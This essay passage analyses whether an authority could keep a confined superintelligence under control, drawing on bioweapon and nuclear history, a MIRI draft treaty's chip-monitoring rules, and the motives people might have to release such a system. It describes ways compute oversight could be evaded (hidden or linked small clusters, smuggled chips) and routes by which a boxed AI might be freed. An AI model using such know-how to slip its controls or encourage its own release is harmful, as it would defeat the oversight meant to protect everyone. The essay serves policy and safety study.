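In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta reported building horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The work cost about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s, so a skilled group might be able to make the virus without stealing anything from Atlanta or Koltsovo. Published AI research could likewise allow a rival to build its own system, however well the authority guards the original.

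### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Britain's first draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The US and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Countries signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

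The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In the run-up to a major war, its factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. The treaty never restrained the Soviet Union, and the size of the programme came to light only when the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

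American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close the programme as many as fifteen times in little over a year. He knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. When Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, delivered the written denial to the Soviet foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to the University of Maryland (2013).

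Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the rest of the leadership, which should worry an authority with a confined AI even more. Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the men in charge, but did neither. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors, then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed in 2014, and Leitenberg wrote that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the work had stopped.

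The US had a smaller problem of the same kind. For more than a year after the US gave up biological weapons in 1969, a double agent working for the FBI and the army told the Soviets that the American program was secretly continuing. Other government agencies did not know about the operation. Leitenberg doubts that the operation affected Soviet decisions, but it is an example of how one office can undermine a whole government's promise.

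However, the Soviet programme kept its technology secret rather well. Western governments did not learn its full scale for well over a decade, and Leitenberg found that virtually nothing seems to have spread from it to other countries. A police state may be able to guard a confined AI for a long time, but it is less clear that its leaders would control the guards.

### Counting the nuclear states

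Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was meant to stop the spread there. It lets these three countries, the US and Russia keep nuclear weapons, though all five have promised to work towards disarmament. All other members give up the bomb and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. MacAskill proposes a similar bargain for countries "in good standing".

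| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Built nuclear weapons and still have them | US, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel (which has never confirmed it), India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Built them and gave them up | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Worked towards a bomb and stopped | Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iraq and Libya, among others |

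The table leaves out Iran, whose intentions are disputed. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, probably six of them by 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four in the 56 years since. The rate fell from about one country every four years before the treaty to one every fourteen years after it. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

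The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. The US used its influence as a protector to get South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying to develop them. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and the programme ended only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice. North Korea joined, but it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

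Sharing the benefits of nuclear technology also helped spread nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI authority that shared its system's inventions would have to consider whether any of them could help a rival build its own advanced AI.

Nuclear nonproliferation is a success by ordinary standards, since nine nuclear powers are much better than twenty-five. The standard for superintelligence may have to be stricter, because a central authority could fail by missing a single rival project.

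### Does the Catholic Church count as stable?

These arrangements are too recent to provide much evidence about whether control can last for centuries, which is why Tegmark turned to the Catholic Church. Kollman (2013), in *Church*, calls it "a marvel of endurance", but also describes how it kept changing. Local leaders repeatedly agreed to give more power to the centre, especially from the mid-nineteenth century, so the papacy's present level of control is fairly recent.

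The Church also split several times. It separated from the Eastern churches in a break usually dated to 1054, and it lost much of northern Europe in the Reformation. Between 1378 and 1417 there were two popes, and eventually three, each with his own supporters among Europe's rulers. If the Church had been guarding a superintelligence in 1378, each pope would have claimed the right to consult it, and whichever one had it would have been under great pressure to use it against the other. The Church recovered after nearly forty years of division, but the AI might have been released within the first year.

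The Catholic Church changed its rules over time. Medieval councils condemned lending money at interest, but the Church accepted more and more exceptions, and by the nineteenth century it had largely stopped objecting to ordinary interest. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned several claims supporting freedom of worship, and in 1965 a Church council endorsed a right to religious freedom. Adapting probably helped the Church survive, but a ban on releasing an AI could not survive that way, because one wrong exception might be permanent.

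So the Church has endured, but it hasn't been stable in the sense that matters here. It is also a single example, picked because it lasted, so its history gives little idea of how long a new institution would probably last, let alone one that had to keep the same rule throughout.

### Is a boxed AI anything like a bomb?

| Case | What the holders tried to control | Who opposed or evaded them | How long control lasted | How it failed or survived |
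|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly | Bombs, designs and most of the uranium then in production | The Soviet government, helped by sympathetic scientists | Four years | Spies copied the design, and the Soviet Union found its own uranium |
| Smallpox | The official stocks of the virus | Iran and others want it destroyed; nobody openly wants it released | About four decades so far | No known escape from the two sites, but stray vials turned up and synthesis may offer another route |
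| Biological Weapons Convention | All development and possession of biological weapons | The Soviet leadership and military | Never, in the Soviet case | A defector exposed the breach, and two leaders failed to end it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | States outside the treaty and a few inside it | Since 1970, in part | Four more countries built weapons, and one of them gave them up |

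A boxed AI could spread more easily than any of these technologies. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed mines, reactors and several years of work to build a bomb. Someone who copied an AI's weights would have the finished system and could run it as soon as they had enough computers. The authority would therefore have to rely on controlling advanced chips, which are scarce somewhat as uranium was.

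The AI would also be useful every day, but only if people put questions to it. By contrast, a virus in a freezer does nothing for the public, and a nuclear weapon deters enemies best when it isn't used. Each new user of the AI might leak something or ask for slightly more access, and the more the AI helps, the more people will want to use it.

Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies do most AI development, much of the science is public, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than an AI project. Hiroshima also showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while the dangers of AI can sound theoretical. Once a country can reliably retaliate against a nuclear attack, extra weapons add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which a better AI stops being worth having.

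Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear attack that kills millions within the hour, whereas the head of an AI company decides whether to release a model, and the harm comes later, when some users misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nothing in nuclear history resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. But she thinks the comparison helps in one way, by drawing attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

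Her point about public release exposes a gap in these cases. The people guarding atomic bombs and smallpox faced spies, foreign governments and their own colleagues, but they never had to refuse something that ordinary people badly wanted. The nearest equivalent is civilian nuclear power, which governments mostly chose to share.

The historian Adam Tooze argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), that people turn to history in uncertain times because the stories they choose have reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race, for example, becomes a story about a danger that governments managed. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the Cold War, but it applies less to the American nuclear monopoly, which offers little reassurance because it lasted only four years.

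Zaidi and Dafoe give the best reply to both critics. They treat the early nuclear years as a single case that could easily have gone differently, so they learn less from the outcome than from how people made decisions. American officials overestimated their lead, trusted a barrier they couldn't fully check and let domestic politics shape their offer to the Soviet Union. Officials in charge of an AI could do the same, because none of this depended on the physics of uranium.

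Most of the differences also make AI harder to control than bombs or viruses were, so the record is more useful as a rough upper limit on how long control could last than as a forecast. The US lost its nuclear monopoly in less than five years despite having nearly all of the uranium then in production, so an authority guarding an AI stored as a file shouldn't count on much longer.

This is only a rough limit, because a few differences help the authority. Advanced chips may be harder to make without foreign help than uranium was to mine. The authority could also consult a superintelligence, which could have worked out what the CIA's 1947 figure of 30 tons of calcium a month meant. But the CIA's analysts already had figures that pointed to the right answer and didn't believe them.

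## Could rival projects be found and stopped?

An authority that wants no rivals has to find the chips that could train another powerful AI, limit what their owners do with them, and catch and punish anyone who cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty with rules for all of this. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published it in November 2025.

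The MIRI draft would ban superintelligence for everyone, including the US and China, which would lead the coalition. It makes no exception for a confined superintelligence, so an authority that held one would have to exempt itself. That authority could still use the draft's methods against everyone else.

### Why start with chips?

Developers need algorithms, data, skilled staff and computing power to build an advanced AI. People can copy and hide algorithms and data, but computing power requires chips, which are physical goods that come from very few places. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using a type of machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new AI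 chip before it reached a buyer.

China is a partial exception, since it now makes some notable AI chips of its own. A secret supply chain elsewhere seems unlikely for now because, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so the two works aren't independent.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and a site with that many needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

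### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips, in one place or linked together, would have to keep them at a declared site open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

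Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. But it applies to clusters far smaller than intelligence agencies can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They rely on each country's government to find the small ones, because it can demand sales records, interview technicians and send in the police. This works well when a company is hiding chips from its government, but badly when the government itself is hiding them from other countries.

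Chips already sold are a bigger problem than new ones. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and armed forces may refuse to let foreigners count the chips in their data centres. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Long public negotiations could therefore make the treaty harder to enforce.

### Watching what the chips do

The MIRI draft sets these limits on training:

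| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it and it uses only listed techniques |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

People could go on running existing models such as ChatGPT, so inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than ordinary use does, so slow cables between chips can hinder training while still allowing ordinary use. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what a site was doing, the site would have to switch its chips off.

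No single method of checking is enough:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Where chips went, including many that secret government projects bought | Smuggled chips and unmonitored factories |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Inspectors and cameras | Missing chips, tampering, and whether chips are off | Undeclared sites |
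| Measurements of power, heat and data traffic | Signs that a site is training a model | Many harmful uses of a finished model |
| Repeating some of the declared work | False statements about what the chips did | Anything on undeclared chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects with many specialists | A few researchers with ordinary computers |

A large secret project would have to get past most of these at once. It would need to buy thousands of chips, power them and recruit experts without anyone noticing or talking. The draft encourages people to talk by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A small project has much less to hide, so it matters how much one can do.

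The draft's inspections also have a weakness. Countries can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the US and China must both approve each inspection in the executive council, so either could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own intelligence operations as well, and the two would probably rely mainly on spying to detect each other's violations.

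The boxed AI adds a difficulty that the draft was meant to avoid. The draft's rules are fairly permissive about running models because Scher and colleagues assume that nobody has built a dangerous one yet. Once one exists, limits on training are not enough. Barnett points out that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. The authority would then have to watch small clusters everywhere, in case one of them was running a copy of its own system.

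### Why a fixed limit weakens

How long a fixed limit on compute lasts depends on how fast better algorithms cut the compute a model needs. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that takes nine units today will take three next year and one the year after.

Suppose that a dangerous model currently takes L operations to train, and the authority sets its limit there. Let U be the largest training run that someone could complete on an unseen cluster. After t years, a dangerous model takes only L/g^t operations. The protection ends when that number falls to U, which gives:

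t = ln(L/U) / ln(g)

If L is 10^26, U is 10^24 and g is 3, the limit protects the authority for about 4.2 years.

The MIRI draft uses a g of 3, which comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If g is 10, the limit lasts two years instead of 4.2. If it is 50, the limit lasts 14 months, and if it is 2, more than six and a half years.

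Two other estimates show how uncertain this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about 10 by comparing models directly, but individual results range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22, but this is weaker evidence here because it is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, not the cost of training them.

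A rival's algorithmic progress may be faster than Epoch AI's best guess, because the rival would be trying to match something that already exists. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress at 16× to 60× per year, which would shorten the 4.2 years to between 13 and 20 months. However, developers catching up today can read published research and learn from published models, and a strict authority would try to prevent both.

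A limit on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. According to Epoch AI, the paper's results imply a g of only 2.23 even for large runs, and small runs would gain less. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and its results were extrapolated to 10^23, so an authority would be unwise to rely on this result.

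The size of the unseen cluster matters as much as g. By the MIRI draft's figures, 16 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in two years. The next table scales that up and gives each hidden cluster one year to train, with L still at 10^26:

| Hidden H100s | Operations in a year | Protection if g = 3 | If g = 10 | If g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^23 | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
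| 100 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 | None | None | None |

Scher and colleagues become unsure that anyone could find a cluster once it is as small as about 1,000 H100s. If the authority missed just one cluster of that size, and g were 10, the authority's protection would last six months.

A rival might be able to use many small clusters instead of one big one. Sixty-three legal clusters of 16 H100s would total just over 1,000 chips and cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. Linking them over the internet to train one model is slower than using a single site, and the draft bans it, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks a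 competent adversary might get around the providers.

### Lower the limit, or stop the research?

The authority can respond by lowering the limit every year. If g is 10, a limit of 10^26 has to fall to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. This keeps law-abiding developers from building something dangerous at a monitored site. The MIRI draft starts at 10^24, well below the level it describes as dangerous, partly to leave a margin for progress.

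But a lower limit does not constrain someone who is already hiding their chips. To constrain them, the authority has to reduce the size of cluster that can go unseen. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the size that owners must declare from 16 H100s to 8. Even if the authority found every larger cluster, halving U would gain less than four months at a g of 10, and the authority would have to search many more buildings. Eventually an ordinary home computer might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they object to governments trying.

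The other option is to reduce g by restricting research. The draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. It would allow research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. If such a ban cut g from 10 to 1.5, the limit in the original example would last eleven years instead of two.

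Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. Governments would track these people's jobs, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. Large secret teams would be hard to assemble because rivals would notice if many well-known researchers disappeared from public life.

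A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large clusters, though, because a new idea might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The transformer alone may have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at a g of 3. A discovery like that could end the authority's protection before anyone outside the project knew about it.

Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can do AI research. The authority's confined AI would presumably be the best AI researcher in the world, so its ideas about cheaper training, which a scientist could memorize and take out, would need nearly as much protection as its weights.

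### What published models change

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores. The leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

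These figures are consistent with the four-month average that Epoch AI found for 2026, but they may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

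Even a gap of ten months would leave little time. If the authority began to register chips only after building its superintelligence, the 120 days in the MIRI draft could last longer than Kimi's entire gap. Nobody knows whether open-weight developers would stay this close until superintelligence, but an authority would be safer if its controls were in place before it had an AI to confine.

Once someone publishes a model's weights, an authority can do little to suppress that model. The weights of the biggest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The MIRI draft accepts this and would let people keep running existing models above its limit, banning only large amounts of further training. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, many of them open. This concession is reasonable for models that aren't very dangerous, but the authority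 could not make it for a published superintelligence.

Published models can also help a rival train its own through distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's abilities for 3% of the compute. So an authority that tolerated powerful open models would be raising g while trying to hold it down. It would have to ban publication before models became dangerous, when its case for a ban would be weakest. Barnett warns that nobody can currently tell in advance at what point models will become dangerous.

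### Punishing a cheat

Under the MIRI draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the executive council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include sabotaging a project with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Except in an emergency, countries would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But any member with credible evidence could take protective action without the council's permission, against another member or a country outside the treaty. The member would have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

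A country could leave with a year's notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack later.

These steps would put real pressure on a small or medium-sized country, which would lose access to AI chips and face opposition from the two largest economies. They would work less well against the US or China, since each could presumably block a finding against itself in the executive council, as it can in the Security Council. If one of them cheated, the other could complain and impose its own sanctions, but after that only sabotage and war would be left.

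The precedents Scher and colleagues cite have the same gap, because the targets, Iran and Iraq, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the US and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The US and its allies bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

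### Another great power

A rival may agree to stop if it also thinks the technology is too dangerous. An authority can also offer the rival something worth more than its project, or use force. To stop companies at home, the authority mostly needs its own laws. A bargain backed by control of chips may well be enough for small states, but a nuclear-armed country with its own AI industry is much harder to stop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

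*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best case for consent. It argues that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather nobody raced to superintelligence and races only because it expects the others to. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government values mutual restraint at 10 and winning a race at 8, because winning carries a risk of war or of losing control of the AI. A race between both sides is worth 3, and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above 60%. Inspections can therefore prevent a race by making each side more confident that the other is holding back. If winning were worth 12, racing would be the better choice even if each side were certain of the other's restraint.

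Enemies can agree to intrusive inspections. Under the 1991 START treaty, the US and the Soviet Union (later Russia) carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. But START let each side keep up to 6,000 deployed warheads, while an authority with a boxed AI would be asking its rival to go without one. In the example above, the other side has already raced and won, so a rival that holds back gets something close to 0.

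Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful, at least with current methods, because the same chips train and run both commercial models and the most dangerous ones. That is why the MIRI draft needs so many kinds of inspection.

So the authority would probably have to bargain. On the same made-up scale, its offer would have to be worth more than the 3 the rival could expect from racing. It could share the AI's inventions, as MacAskill proposes for countries in "good standing", or let the rival put its own questions to the system. The rival would also want a guarantee that the authority would keep its promises after growing stronger. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres. These might reassure a rival about new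 training, but neither country could prove it had no secret copy of a finished model. Barnett describes verifiable deletion of a model's weights as an unsolved problem.

Rivals could also use force against the leading project. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other states have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They are most concerned that it could disable another country's nuclear deterrent. A rival might judge that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would delay the project without starting a nuclear war. It would hold back only if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win the race itself. A comfortable lead is therefore dangerous, because rivals would no longer expect to win.

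Their argument is about a project that hasn't finished, but an authority with a working superintelligence could still be in danger, because a confined system cannot defend anyone by itself. People have to ask it to design weapons or defences, check the designs and build them, which could take months or years. A rival that knew about the system would have that long to attack, and the more cautiously the authority used its AI, the longer the rival would have.

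In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the same threat can keep the peace. They call their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and end with physical attacks. They recommend building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

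This doesn't require trust or a treaty, and large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to act against others. But that is less reassuring when the authority is keeping a boxed AI, because it has not given up the technology itself. Other governments might see a strike on a rival project as an attempt to protect the authority's monopoly, and side with the rival.

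The bigger objection is that sabotage has to come at the right time. A state that attacks too early starts a conflict over an ordinary commercial project, and Barnett warns that there are no clear points of no return, so nobody can say exactly when an attack would be justified. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, even though they had uranium and factories to look for. Attacking too late is worse, because destroying the cluster that trained a model leaves any copies elsewhere intact. Nuclear deterrence also works because each side can be fairly sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas a state planning sabotage has to be sure of finding the project beforehand.

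Sabotage could still be useful, because damaging a data centre might delay a rival by months and the threat of damage could make a bargain more attractive. But a great power can rebuild, hide its next project better and retaliate, so the authority would need an agreement before the delay ended. It would probably have to share control of the boxed AI with the rival, including decisions about who uses it and whether to release it.

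## Who would want the system released, and why?

If the authority shared control with a former rival, both governments would still face people at home who wanted the system released. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) gives five reasons people might free a confined AI on purpose: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical or philosophical belief, desperation, and confidence that the AI is safe. Most of these people want something the AI can provide and might settle for more access to it, but a few would want it free regardless of what it provided.

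### Companies, armies and criminals

A confined AI can work only as fast as people read its answers, while a free one could run a factory or a trading desk around the clock. Sotala argues that a firm whose competitors put AI in charge has to do the same or lose to them. He expects startups to move first, because established companies have more to lose if the AI malfunctions. Big losses have not deterred businesses before. Finance went on trusting automated systems with enormous sums after a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

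An authority with the only superintelligence would have ended the race between developers, but customers could easily start competing for access to the AI. If the authority let one drug company consult it and turned another away, the second company and its investors would soon lobby for access and, if that failed, for the AI's release.

A popular model brings in money quickly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. Companies still sometimes hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have even called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Their calls suggest that at least some of these companies don't feel able to slow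 down alone.

President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Generals could say the same about confining an AI, and could also argue that they need to act faster than confinement allows. Sotala describes an American plan to move soldiers from "in the loop", where a person has to order each attack, to "on the loop", where they supervise the weapon and step in if something goes wrong. By 2012 the operators of some missile defences had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, because incoming rockets left no time for a longer decision. Those systems were simple and the examples are old, but the reasoning still applies. A commander facing a rival's unconfined AI could argue that most decisions in a war have to be made that quickly.

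The evidence on criminals is thinner. Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* quotes the US State Department as saying in October 2023 that North Korean and criminal groups were trying to use AI models to write malicious software. That suggests they want powerful models, but a criminal would usually do better with a stolen copy than with a freed AI that need not obey anyone. A terrorist who wanted destruction for its own sake might prefer release. Either would probably need to bribe or threaten an insider, so stopping them is mostly a job for the authority's security staff.

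### People with little time left

A person close to death, from illness or because they are losing a war, could rationally free even a dangerous AI if it offered a small chance of survival. Bostrom (2026) quantifies this tradeoff in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

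The result depends heavily on that enormous gain. Suppose success added only 20 years to each life. Someone with R years left would then gain on average if x were below 20/(R + 20):

| Years left without release | Highest risk at which release still lengthens life on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 25% |

A student and a dying patient could agree that release carried a 60% risk and still, out of self-interest, disagree about whether to release the system. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, though he adds that many old people would rather wait for their grandchildren's sake. In the poll that Fortune covered, people under 30 worried more about the speed of AI than people over 60 did. That fits his argument, but many other things could explain it.

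Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy. The patient in the first row would also be accepting a 95% risk on behalf of everyone else. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom also compares having superintelligence with having none, whereas the authority would already have one working on medicine. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could make it best to launch considerably later, and that they might come from specialised uses of the AI without full deployment. The authority's best reply to dying patients is therefore to have the AI work on their diseases first. That may not be enough, since new drugs still have to go through long trials. A patient who knows that the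 AI has designed a cure has a strong reason to want the trials shortened, and might come to see the AI's confinement as another delay.

The most careful argument for release in Bostrom's paper allows for a pause before launch. He expects researchers to learn about an AI's safety fastest in the first weeks or months after they have the finished system, a little more slowly for about a year, and eventually very slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years. He assumed these rates rather than measuring them. But an authority that planned to keep its AI boxed for fifty years would have to explain why the fourth year of study was worth the lives lost to the delay. Bostrom puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, a number that any campaign for release would surely use.

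In his models, even doubling the world's death rate shortens the best pause only modestly, so most epidemics and recessions would be poor reasons to release the system. A leader who is about to lose a war or a power struggle at home, and expects to be killed afterwards, would have a stronger reason to release it.

### People who side with the AI

Some people may think that confinement wrongs the AI. Sotala notes that even a designer who was sure an AI could not suffer might come to see it as a child and feel that it deserved to act for itself.

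Sympathy of this kind is fairly common. Anthis and Ladak (2024) found that in 2023 one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Two years later, Verasight polled 353 Americans who had used AI for emotional support. *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% wanted rights similar to a human's, and 34% wanted none. The sample is small, and respondents who favored limited rights might have meant humane treatment in confinement rather than release.

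Americans' support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, according to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*. But opposing the creation of such an AI doesn't settle what to do once an authority has built and confined one. Someone who opposed the project out of concern for the AI might want it shut down or freed.

Attachment to a particular model has already produced a protest movement. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default for more than a year, with GPT-5. Users demanded the old model back under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 of the users' posts. In about 27% of them, users expressed a personal bond with the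 model, and in 13% they said they relied on it for things like work.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. A petition, *Save GPT-4o*, objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models without asking. An OpenAI executive had confirmed that the service could change models when a conversation turned emotional, which partly supports the objection. The petition, which had 463 signatures, also asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build their own versions.

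Few of the protesters wanted anything like release. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that made a specific demand, 42% wanted continued access to GPT-4o, 12% raised the rights or welfare of users or AI, and only 3.5% wanted the model preserved for the long term or available to run independently. These figures are approximate, because Wu sorted the posts with an AI model and has not finished checking the results. They still suggest that an authority could satisfy most attached users by promising not to take the AI away. It could also keep attachments from forming by having staff relay the AI's answers in plain prose. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the attachment as a safety problem in itself, because users may fight to keep a model that its developer wants to withdraw.

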